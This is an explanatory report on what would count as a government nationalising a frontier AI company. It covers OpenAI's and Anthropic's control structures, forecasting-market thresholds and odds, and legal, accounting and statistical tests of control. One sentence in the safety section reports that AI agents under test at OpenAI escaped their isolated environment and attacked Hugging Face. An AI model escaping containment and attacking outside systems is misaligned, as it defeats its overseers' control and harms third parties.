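# When has a government nationalised a frontier AI company? Judging state control of an AI developer

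## What it means for a state to control an AI company

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership, or of control over it, from private hands to a national government. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, oil fields and banks, and most of these cases were easy to recognise because a law passed, the state acquired the shares and new managers took over. Nationalisation is harder to identify with frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The most frequently mentioned are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A government can influence these companies without owning any shares. It can attach conditions to its contracts, delay a release, vet staff, or put pressure on the cloud companies that house the computers. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review,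 describes formal seizure as the extreme end of a long range of controls. It argues that the important questions are who has custody of the models, who may release them and who has the final say on their use.

If control comes in degrees, judging whether a government has nationalised an AI company requires a threshold. From here on, this report examines the threshold of dominant, largely exclusive authority over the company's management.

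### Why anyone proposes it

The security argument for state control starts from what the models can do. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review essay argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities matter too much for a company to treat them as ordinary product launches. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, made the point more bluntly in early 2026. According to Futurism, he told an industry summit that if Silicon Valley takes away office jobs and also spurns the military, its technology will be nationalised. Karp was warning his peers, not recommending nationalisation.

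The safety worry is that a private company under commercial pressure will build or release something that nobody can control. A draft bill by the US senator Marsha Blackburn comes nearest to turning this worry into policy. It mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review essay treats the phrase as early contingency planning. An incident in July 2026 has since given the worry some substance. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own systems were responsible. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, wants the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to do its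 job, and does not conclude that the state should take over.

A government may also want the public to share in the financial gains from AI. In June 2026, President Trump showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading developers. A stake would give the public a share of the profits whether or not it brought any say in the business. Ownership alone can therefore satisfy this aim, while security and safety require some control over the company's decisions.

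The idea has some tentative sympathy inside the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that he had long thought building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) might be better as a government project. He added that he did not know, and that such a project did not look very likely on the current course. By June, when OpenAI filed for a stock market listing, he was arguing that AI should be spread widely and that neither a handful of companies nor governments should control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

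### Owning a company and running it

Shareholders own a company and have a claim on its profits. Their shares usually carry votes, which they use to elect a board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and the other executives run the business from day to day. In the simplest case, each share carries one vote, so anyone who buys more than half of the shares can elect the board and, through it, choose the chief executive.

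AI developers have deliberately separated ownership from control. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the operating company and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But the foundation appoints every member of the operating company's board. A government that had bought Microsoft's entire stake at that point would have owned more of OpenAI than the foundation did, yet could not have appointed any of its directors.

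### The threshold and its four parts

Managerial control is the power to make or direct the decisions that a company's board and executives normally make. A government has taken managerial control when its authority is dominant, largely exclusive, broad and lasting. A government can meet some of these criteria without meeting all of them.

The state's authority is *dominant* if its decision prevails on most important matters when it and the company disagree. If a developer sells to the army because it likes the contract, that doesn't show who would prevail in a dispute. Formal rights don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's board, for example, had the right to dismiss Altman and did so on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back while most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic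 Goes Public*). A government with formal rights over a developer could also be forced to back down, especially since so much of a developer's value lies in researchers who can resign.

Authority is *exclusive* when the owners, board and executives can no longer settle important matters without the state. Suppose a ministry prevails in every dispute with a developer but starts only two a year. It dominates where it intervenes, but its authority is far from exclusive because the company decides everything else alone. Authority can also be exclusive without being dominant. If every budget needs the signatures of both a minister and the board, the company can't act without the state, but the state can't impose a budget either. The word "largely" allows for delegation, because nobody runs a company of thousands alone. A state-appointed manager who leaves the engineers to their work still holds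 the authority because he can take back any decision at any time.

*Scope* is the range of decisions the authority covers. A state with complete power over only one product, or only military sales, has too narrow a scope to count as running the company.

*Duration* separates running a company from intervening in it. An order that lapses once engineers repair a fault is an intervention, even if it gives the government total control while it lasts. A government that installs its own managers with no end date is running the company from the first day, even if it hands the company back a year later. No specific number of weeks divides the two, and people can reasonably disagree about cases in between. Forecasters need a more precise criterion because they must settle their questions by a set date.

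### Power to direct and veto power

A government with the power to direct a company can make it do something, while a government with only a veto can stop the company from doing something but cannot choose what it does instead. With a veto over releases, a government could keep a model off the market indefinitely, but it could not get a model trained, obtain one for its army or choose who leads the research.

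Both the power to direct and the power to veto exist inside OpenAI. The chief executive, or someone he designates, holds the power to direct. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling models with dangerous capabilities, he decides whether a model is safe enough to release after an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the Attorney General dropped any objection to the company's 2025 reorganisation, sets out this authority. The committee can also require mitigation measures without halting a release, which is more than a veto because the committee can specify what must be fixed and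 how. The memorandum does not let it order OpenAI to train or release a model.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no pushback. So the veto works when the company goes along with it. But dominance depends on who would prevail if the company refused, and these two cases don't show that.

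A body that can reject every plan until it gets the one it wants comes close to directing the company, and a company that often needs approval will start drafting plans with the approver in mind. The two powers still differ when the government wants a particular result and the company would rather do nothing, because only a power to direct lets the government make the company act.

### Ten decisions that make up management

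To judge scope, one needs a list of what the management of an AI developer actually decides. These ten cover most of it.

1. **Appointing the chief executive**, which includes dismissing one.
2. **Choosing the board**, whose members supervise the chief executive.
3. **Setting the budget and raising capital.** Developers commit to computing power years ahead, and many of their other choices depend on whether the money is there.
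4. **Starting or stopping a training run**, the long computation that produces a new model.
5. **Releasing or withdrawing a model**, to the public or to a chosen group.
6. **Setting rules of use**, meaning what customers may and may not do with a model. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, was a rule of this kind.
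7. **Choosing customers**, including which governments to serve.
8. **Holding the model weights**, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Whoever has a copy and enough computers can run the model without the company.
9. **Hiring and clearing staff**, where clearing means the security vetting that decides who may work on what.
10. **Distributing profits**, or deciding to reinvest them.

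Counting how many of the ten decisions a state controls would be misleading, because some matter more than others. Choosing the board and choosing the chief executive matter most. Whoever makes those two decisions can replace the people who make the other eight, although using them to change the other decisions is slow. Control over profits matters least, since a tax or a large shareholding can divert most of a company's profits to the state while the managers carry on as before. Control over model weights is an unusual case, because a government with a copy could use today's model as it liked and still have no authority over the people who will train the next one.

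### Who holds these decisions in late 2026

At all four companies, executives normally make most of the ten decisions, supervised by a board. The companies differ in who picks the board, who can overrule it and who can stop a release.

**OpenAI** consists of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public mission as well as returns for shareholders. The foundation alone appoints the group's directors. It can also remove them, though according to Not For Private Gain's *November update* it is not the only one that can. The foundation's other powers are mostly vetoes. Under the California memorandum, the group needs its written approval to change the mission, to sell material assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, to create new shares that vote in board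 elections. The foundation's board also has the final say if the foundation and the group disagree about what staff, research or access to models the foundation reasonably needs for its mission.

Most of the people who hold these powers also sit on the group's board, so the powers are less formidable than they look on paper. When the structure took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director who was not on both boards. The two bank chief executives whose appointment Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* also joined both. Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, has only an observer's seat at the group, as Kolter does. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the business. It also asks whether the foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing,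 which OpenAI may seek in 2027.

Two American states already have a small role in OpenAI's structure. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission, and may hire experts to review the transaction at the foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general obtained a rule that the group's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security (Delaware News, 2025). The Delaware rule shapes how directors reason about one class of decisions, but OpenAI still makes those decisions, so the arrangement falls far short on dominance and scope. Also, neither attorney general acts for a national government.

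**Anthropic** is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Two shares matter more for control than the roughly 980 million it sold. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The other share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders run by majority vote. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Each founder owns only about 3.2% of the ordinary stock after the sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

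NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that neither share carries any claim on profits. A government could buy every ordinary share in Anthropic, for more than a trillion dollars, and still lose a general shareholder vote by 49.9% to 50.1%. If it somehow obtained the trust's one share, it could elect a majority of the board without owning any part of the business.

Even that might not amount to running the company. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly and has to work through the directors it elects. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's registration statement, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year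 terms once most of the founders have left. That would slow down anyone trying to replace the whole board. It is also unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on this.

Anthropic's other vulnerability is its need for money. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). To meet these obligations, it will have to keep raising capital or keep growing very fast. So far it has raised capital without giving up control. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were among the technology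 companies that invested a further $26 billion alongside the public sale, and they took non-voting shares, according to the German market report *Anthropic-IPO*. A government that supplied capital could ask for voting shares instead.

**Google DeepMind** is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside shareholders of its own. Its largest decisions go to Alphabet's chief executive and board. As of 2025, Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. **xAI** is also part of a larger company, the rocket maker SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, and the listing concentrated power in his hands, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Of the four developers, xAI comes closest to having one person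 whose agreement would be enough.

A government could take over Google DeepMind or xAI without taking over its parent company. If it decided what Google DeepMind trains, releases and sells, and who leads it, it would control a frontier AI developer even if Alphabet's managers kept the search engine and the advertising business. It could control xAI in the same way and leave the rocket business to the parent's managers. But both units get their money from their parents, so a state that left the parent alone would have to find another way to pay for the computers.

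## How forecasters have defined nationalisation of an AI company

The most explicit thresholds for nationalising an AI company have appeared on forecasting sites. Someone must eventually settle each forecasting question yes or no, and people with money or reputation at stake will dispute unclear wording, so careful question writers say in advance what would count. Nathan Young posted the most detailed of these thresholds in December 2024 on Manifold, where traders bet with play money, and Metaculus, which combines forecasters' probabilities.

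### Young's "hard" and "soft" thresholds

Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and any other frontier company. Only action by the US federal government before 2030 counts.

A company can undergo "hard" nationalisation in two ways. In the first, the government acquires a majority of both the ownership and the votes. In the second, it exercises "comprehensive control", for example because most of these four signs are present:

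- all staff become federal employees with security clearances;
- the government appoints the executives, or has to approve their appointment;
- all the company's research and intellectual property is classified and belongs to the government;
- the government is the only legal distributor of the company's products.

"Soft nationalisation" usually means growing state influence through partial powers, without a transfer of ownership. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, used the phrase for a gradual process. They thought a new Manhattan Project unrealistic in an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding. Young's version is a checklist. Any hard nationalisation also counts as soft. Otherwise the company must meet at least one condition in two of three categories:

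- Management: permanent government liaisons inside the company with broad oversight authority; two or more voting directors appointed by the government; or federal approval of executive appointments.
- Operations: federal licences for training runs above a certain size; permits for large amounts of computing power; government approval of large contracts, foreign customers or military deployments; mandatory clearances for some researchers; cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's standard ones; or a duty to show research to federal agencies before publishing it.
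- Finance: a golden share, meaning a special share that carries vetoes over major decisions; government ownership of more than 25% of the voting shares; or a cap on private investors' profits or compulsory profit-sharing with the government.

Young's question also covers any successor that inherits most of a developer's staff and intellectual property, so the government couldn't avoid a "yes" by moving the researchers and models into a new agency. The question defines "other" frontier companies as those whose models have more than a trillion parameters and took more than $10 million of computing and 10^24 calculations to train. These thresholds are fixed, so companies well behind the leaders may qualify as models grow. In early 2025 the question still referred to "any company", and one reader asked whether Palantir would count.

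If the answer is unclear on 1 January 2030, settlement can wait up to 30 days, after which the question settles "no". The evidence has to come from public sources such as government documents, company filings, court records and reputable news reports, so a takeover that stayed secret would not count. The soft clause mistakenly names only OpenAI where it should say "the company", and a trader with enough at stake could use that error to dispute the settlement.

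### Testing the clauses

Suppose the Commerce Department permanently stations an official at a developer and gives the official broad authority to inspect its work, and Congress imposes cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's usual ones. The official satisfies a management condition and the rules satisfy an operations condition, so the company has undergone soft nationalisation. Yet the official can't overrule anyone, and the company's board and executives still make all ten of the decisions that make up management.

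This false alarm arises because the checklist counts the state's points of contact with a company but does not measure who would prevail in a disagreement. It also gives a security rule the same weight as government approval of every foreign customer. Banks and drug makers are subject to licences, inspections and mandatory standards, but they are not generally considered state-run. Young offered "soft" as a measure of something short of a full takeover, and it works fairly well as that, but its probability is not the chance that a government will run an AI company.

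Suppose the president removes a developer's chief executive, suspends the board and installs a manager who makes every decision for six months. The staff keep their private contracts, the company keeps its intellectual property, and customers keep buying from it. Only one of the four signs of hard nationalisation is present. Young wrote "such as" before his list, so he could still count this as comprehensive control, but a literal reader would not. Even soft nationalisation is doubtful, because the appointment satisfies a management condition but nothing has changed in finance, and the operations category applies only if the manager's signature on a contract counts as government approval.

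The wording misses a real takeover here because three of the four signs describe the legal status of staff, property and products after a state has absorbed a company. A government can run a company without changing that status, and it might prefer to do so, since researchers could resign if they had to become federal employees.

The ownership route has a similar weakness. It requires both ownership and votes, which are separate at Anthropic. A government that bought every ordinary share there would fail the test because it lacked votes. If it instead obtained the trust's single share, it could choose most of the board but would still fail because it lacked ownership. At a company whose ordinary shares carry votes, a government that bought 51% and left the managers alone would meet the definition of hard nationalisation immediately. It would do so even if it sold the shares a week later,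 because neither threshold has a minimum duration.

The soft list also has no condition for an order to train a particular model or serve a particular customer. Most of its operational conditions describe powers to inspect, approve or refuse. A government could therefore dictate a developer's research programme through a series of orders without satisfying the operations category, although such orders are among the clearest examples of a power to direct.

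### Asking who manages the company

Manifold's smaller question, *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, comes closer to requiring dominant, largely exclusive authority. It defines control as "direct managerial authority", which must be dominant but need not be complete, and control over a technology must also be "somewhat exclusive". A board majority of government officers acting in their official capacity would count, as would credible reports that the government consistently directed the chief executive's major decisions or successfully pressured him over them. Contracts, voluntary cooperation and an FBI raid would not count. Under this definition, the inspector with the cybersecurity rules does not amount to a takeover but the six-month manager does, which seems right in both cases.

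Some of the listed examples go beyond the definition. If the National Security Agency copied Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the question would settle "yes", even though Anthropic would keep its own copy and operate as before. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the phrase "somewhat exclusive". A forced shutdown would also count, even if the government never had formal authority inside the company, on the grounds that closing a company means exercising managerial authority.

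The author promises to use "reasonable judgement" on edge cases, and deciding when pressure had become consistent and successful would require a lot of it. Traders are therefore betting partly on how one person will interpret the news. Young's checklist is easier to settle, but it often measures the wrong thing.

### Settling by headline

A forecasting question can rely on other people's use of the word "nationalisation" instead of defining it. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* resolves "yes" if leading news networks or the government call an event a nationalisation. It excludes relationships that merely resemble those between the government and military contractors.

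Journalists use the word "nationalisation" loosely. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* (March 2026) covered the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government had not taken over anything. It quoted the podcast host Kevin Roose, who worried that the industry was living through "an early dress rehearsal" for something like nationalisation. The Cairo Review essay says that soft nationalisation is already under way but that the United States is not close to formal nationalisation, so a trader on either side could quote it.

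The question could also wrongly settle "no" if the networks use the government's term for what happened. A government that takes over a company may have political reasons to call the takeover a partnership or an emergency measure.

Forecasters have met this problem outside AI. A commenter on *Will the US experience a constitutional crisis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the forecast was in some ways more about Wikipedia's policies than about the US government. Another replied that some media source has to settle such a question, and that changes in the odds remain informative as long as the source's policies stay the same. That is a fair defence of following the trend in the odds, but it helps less with "nationalisation", because news networks have no common policy on the word and one dramatic story could change how they use it.

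The same Manifold question also settles "yes" if the government creates a project that becomes the country's leading AI lab. This could happen without any company losing control of its business. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a stronger competitor, but their boards and executives would still run them.

The same events count as nationalisation under some of the four wordings but not others. The company in this table is Anthropic, except in the third row, where it is a hypothetical developer with ordinary shares.

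| Invented event | Young's "soft" | Young's "hard" | "Direct managerial authority" | Use of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector and strict cybersecurity rules | Yes | No | No | Depends on the press |
| State-appointed manager for six months | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the press |
| Government buys 51% of shares and votes, leaves managers alone | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Depends on the press |
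| Intelligence agency copies the models and leaves | No | No | Yes | Depends on the press |
| New government lab overtakes every company | No | No | No | Yes |

### The odds

Young's question also appears on Metaculus as *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024). CoinRithm, a site that republishes market odds, gives more recent odds from Manifold in *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*. Other questions use simpler wording. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers AI projects as well as companies, while Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires the government to assume "ownership or control". For a contract on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, the test is "operational control", according to Octagon AI, a market analysis site.

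| Event | Deadline | Probability | Participants | Date of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier company, "soft" (Manifold) | 2030 | 78% | 9 | September 2025 |
| The same (CoinRithm) | 2030 | 79% | 12 | June 2026 |
| Any frontier company, "hard" (Manifold) | 2030 | 47% | 9 | September 2025 |
| Any frontier company, "soft" (Metaculus) | 2030 | 75% | 2 | November 2025 |
| Any frontier company, "hard" (Metaculus) | 2030 | 40% | 2 | November 2025 |
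| Control of Anthropic or its technologies (Manifold) | 2030 | 22% | 7 | September 2024 |
| First lab "nationalized", by use of the word (Manifold) | 2030 | 31% | 3 | February 2025 |
| Ownership or control of a major lab (Manifold) | 2029 | 23% | 9 | September 2025 |
| Control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | 2029 | 20% | 82 | November 2025 |
| Operational control of any private AI company or project (Octagon AI) | 2030 | 40% | 419 contracts traded | June 2026 |

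Most of these numbers deserve little weight. Young's Manifold question already stood at 78% for soft nationalisation and 45% for hard in January 2025, with seven traders. The soft figure barely changed during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and a temporary government restriction on one of Anthropic's models, which suggests that few people were revisiting the question.

The two Metaculus forecasters' figures also fit together suspiciously well. They gave soft nationalisation a 25% chance at OpenAI, 22% at Anthropic, 12% at Google DeepMind, 25% at xAI and 34% at some other frontier firm. If these were independent events, the chance of at least one would be

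1 − (0.75 × 0.78 × 0.88 × 0.75 × 0.66) ≈ 75%,

which is exactly their figure for any company. But the events are not independent. A licensing law or a national emergency would affect several developers at once, and such overlap makes the chance of at least one lower than the formula gives. The Manifold traders did allow for it. Their separate soft odds ran from 39% for Google DeepMind to 64% for other firms, which would imply about 98% under independence, yet they put the chance for any company at 78%.

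A bigger conflict is that nine Manifold traders gave hard nationalisation a 47% chance, while 82 Metaculus forecasters gave government control only 20%. Nearly every hard nationalisation would also put a company under government control, so control should be at least about as likely. A one-year difference in deadlines can't plausibly explain the gap. The larger group's estimate is the better guide, though it predates the events of 2026.

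CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* puts that Manifold question at 65% among 39 forecasters in June 2026, up from 42% in early 2025. CoinRithm published no settlement criteria with the figure, so the rise could reflect greater fear of a takeover or a broader definition of nationalisation.

### A workshop on who will build advanced AI

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a more careful exercise, which addressed a different question. It was a three-hour online workshop organised by the think tank IAPS, with a facilitator from the RAND Corporation. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory.

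The organisers asked participants to imagine that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States first develops an AI system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build it. To lead a project, the government had to decide whether and when development started and stopped, and acquire the final model so that it could deploy it as it saw fit. It didn't need the only copy, and a private company could do all the work. Neither a White House power to halt training nor a law requiring the company to hand over a copy of the finished model would be enough by itself, but the two together could be.

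Participants first made their own estimates, then saw one another's under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and revised. Their final estimates averaged 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The group divided the 34% among five scenarios:

- a government-led consortium of several labs, 14%;
- a single company working under a voluntary contract, 9%;
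- a government lab from start to finish, 4%;
- nationalisation during the project, 4%;
- a company compelled by law to do the work, 3%, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders.

The organisers had collected historical data on 35 American innovations in five reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. Government-led projects had produced 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of those with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the important AI systems. The organisers' model weighted the five classes equally and gave a 59% chance that the government would lead this project too, with an interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates slightly because of the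 data, but ended far below 59%. Several thought that the system might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project, or that the government would prefer to let private companies lead.

The 34% and 4% figures do not measure the chance of a takeover. The 34% includes cases where a company voluntarily builds the system under contract, even if its board and executives keep control of everything else. The 4% covers only a project that begins at a private lab and finishes at a government one. If the state took over the company before the project began, the result would count as a government lab, and if it took over several companies and combined them, the result would count as a consortium. A takeover after the system was finished would not fit any category, although two participants thought nationalisation was more likely at that point because the government would have seen the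 results. The takeover of a developer that came second would not fit any category either.

Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* has the same limitation. It covers only the group that first develops AGI, and asks whether that group will belong to a nationalised organisation. The forecast stood at 12% among 69 forecasters in December 2024.

One workshop participant thought nationalisation less likely because none of the 35 innovations had come about that way. But the organisers had sampled technologies to learn who built them. Estimating how often governments take over companies would require a sample of companies, including those whose owners lost control during wars and banking crises.

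## Tests of control in law, accounting and national statistics

Statisticians, accountants, regulators and judges were deciding who controls companies long before forecasters asked who controls AI developers. Finding that a government controls a company can add the company's debts to the government's own, or give an artist free speech rights against a railway. Each profession worries about different mistakes, so their tests can give different results for the same company.

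### Public or private in the national accounts

Governments can hide spending and borrowing in companies they control. To prevent this, statisticians classify a company as public or private according to who controls it, whatever its legal form. For the IMF, which monitors governments' economic policies, De Clerck and Wickens (2015), in *Government Finance Statistics Manual 2014*, set out rules that let analysts compare public finances across countries. EU members follow the European Parliament and Council's *European System of National and Regional Accounts in the European Union* (2013), or ESA 2010 for short. Under both, control means the ability to determine a company's general policy, and statisticians look for the same eight indicators:

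- the government owns a majority of the votes;
- it controls the board;
- it controls the appointment and removal of key personnel;
- it controls key committees;
- it holds a golden share;
- it regulates the company unusually tightly;
- it is the dominant customer;
- it lends to the company on conditions that give it control.

Under ESA 2010, any one of three indicators can be enough to establish control: a majority of the votes, rights over a majority of the board, or rights over a majority of the committees that decide matters such as pay and business strategy. ESA 2010 gives these as examples, so others might also be enough. Rights over the chief executive or finance director count for more if those officers effectively set the company's policy.

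Rights over the board include the right to veto or remove most of its members. A government that could reject any director but name none would therefore control the company for statistical purposes. This is a broad definition of control, since the people who pick the candidates still have a large say in who runs the business.

The other indicators require more judgement. A golden share indicates control only if its powers influence the company's current policy. Statisticians disregard powers reserved for emergencies until the government uses them, and then they usually reclassify the company at once.

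A government may control a company that sells only to the state, but having other customers, or even being able to find some, is evidence against control. A government ban on serving anyone else suggests control. Loan conditions are also evidence of control when they are stricter than a bank would normally impose. Regulation counts only when it effectively dictates the company's general policy, which price controls on a privatised utility do not necessarily do. Similarly, a licence requirement for large training runs would not make an AI developer publicly controlled as long as the company still chose its own research and products.

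Statisticians add together the rights of all public bodies. If a ministry held 30% of a developer's votes and a state-owned bank held another 25%, they would classify the company as public. A government may also gain control through a special law or decree without owning any shares. British statisticians had to consider this possibility for British Steel in 2025.

Control in the statistical sense allows considerable independence. Statisticians place central banks in the public sector even when private investors own all their shares, and even though the banks decide monetary policy largely on their own. Statisticians also recognise shared control, and assign half of a commercial venture to each sector if a public body and a private one control it equally. A public classification is therefore good evidence that the state can set a company's overall direction, but weak evidence that it makes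 the decisions managers normally make.

ESA 2010 also defines nationalisation as a government taking control of specific assets or an entire corporation, usually by acquiring most or all of the corporation's shares. Because of the word "usually", the definition can also cover a takeover without a purchase.

### When accountants combine two companies

A company's shareholders need to know about debts and losses in the businesses it controls. IFRS 10, an accounting standard used in much of the world outside the United States, therefore requires a parent company to publish consolidated accounts, which present the parent and its subsidiaries as one economic unit. The three elements of control, all of which ICAEW's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* describes as necessary, are:

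1. power over the other company;
2. exposure, or rights, to returns that vary with how that company performs;
3. the ability to use the power to affect those returns.

Power is the present ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the returns. At an AI developer, these activities would include research, training, product releases and raising capital. An investor with this ability has power even if it has never used it. Purely protective rights, such as a lender's right to stop a borrower from selling its main assets, do not give an investor power.

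An investor can control a company without holding a majority of the votes. In one of the standard's examples, an investor has 48% of the votes, while thousands of other shareholders hold no more than 1% each and have no arrangement to act together. The investor has power because the others are very unlikely to outvote it. A government with less than half of the votes in a listed developer could likewise control it if the rest were spread among many small shareholders.

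The requirement for returns is harder to apply to governments. Suppose a state put an official in charge of a developer but took none of the profits and bore none of the losses. A strict accountant might find that the state did not control the company, because it had no financial return to affect. IPSASB's *IPSAS 35* (2024), the standard for public bodies, is based mainly on IFRS 10 but replaces "returns" with "benefits", which can include progress towards a policy goal. Under IPSAS 35, regulating a company or being a customer it depends on does not by itself give a government power over it.

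Statisticians go further and leave benefits out of the test. A 2005 draft by an IMF task force explained that governments generally control companies for reasons of public policy, so they benefit in some way whenever they have control, and there is no need to check for benefits separately. This approach is better for judging a takeover, because a government may want a developer's models for its army and have no interest in dividends.

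### Foreign control of an American business

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews transactions for risks to national security. It can examine mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreign person, including a foreign government, control of an American business, as the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) explains.

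eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control much more broadly than accountants do. It covers any direct or indirect power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not the holder exercises it or receives returns from it. The power can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement.

The regulation gives ten examples of important matters. They include budgets, major contracts, new lines of business, the closure or substantial alteration of a research facility, the appointment of senior managers and the dismissal of staff with access to sensitive technology. They also include the company's policies on confidential technical information, which for an AI developer would cover the protection of model weights. The list does not name training runs or model releases, but it extends to "similarly important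 matters".

A minority investor can hold some vetoes without controlling a company, such as the power to block the sale of substantially all its assets or to stop it from guaranteeing a majority investor's debts. Beyond a short list of such protections, the Committee judges each veto case by case.

The worked examples show how little an investor needs:

| Foreign investor's stake | Other rights | Control? |
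|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | Appoints one of seven directors and has only the standard protections | No |
| 20% | Has irrevocably agreed to stay passive and has two standard protections | No |

Several parties can control a business at the same time. In another example, a general partner runs an investment fund, while two limited partners can each veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards. All three have control. A party may meet the definition even if it can only veto decisions.

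This breadth makes sense for a screening rule, because a finding of control lets the Committee examine a deal, which it may then approve. Overlooking a hostile government's influence could do much more harm than reviewing a harmless investment, so false alarms are acceptable. They are less acceptable when judging whether a government has taken over a company.

### What the owner has lost

Under an investment treaty, a foreign investor can claim compensation if the host government expropriates its business. Arbitrators therefore look at what the owner can no longer do, whether the government has formally acquired the business or has left the owner with little more than legal title.

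Pope & Talbot, an American company with a lumber subsidiary in British Columbia, argued that Canada's export controls on softwood lumber had expropriated its Canadian business, contrary to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada had introduced the controls to carry out a 1996 agreement with the United States. The arbitrators, Dervaird, Greenberg and Belman, rejected that argument in *Interim Award* in June 2000. They held that expropriation requires substantial interference with the owner's ability to use, enjoy or dispose of its property, according to the Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement* (2001).

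To decide whether the interference was substantial, the arbitrators went through the ways in which a state might push an owner aside. Pope & Talbot still controlled its subsidiary and directed its daily operations, and Canada had not:

- detained any officers or employees;
- supervised their work;
- taken the proceeds of sales, apart from taxes;
- interfered with the activities of managers or shareholders;
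- prevented the payment of dividends;
- interfered with the appointment of directors or managers.

The arbitrators accepted that a government could expropriate a business through regulation, because exempting all regulation would have left investors with little protection, but they found that lower profits were not enough to show expropriation. Pope & Talbot later won about $527,000 for a breach of a different article of the agreement, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*.

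This list comes closer than any of the other legal material to describing managerial control, but it is weaker as a threshold. Canada had done none of these things, so the arbitrators did not have to decide how many would have amounted to a taking, or whether control over appointments mattered more than control over dividends.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had harder cases to decide, because Iran had appointed managers to many businesses during the Iranian revolution without formally expropriating them. The two countries created the tribunal in 1981 to settle claims arising largely from the revolution.

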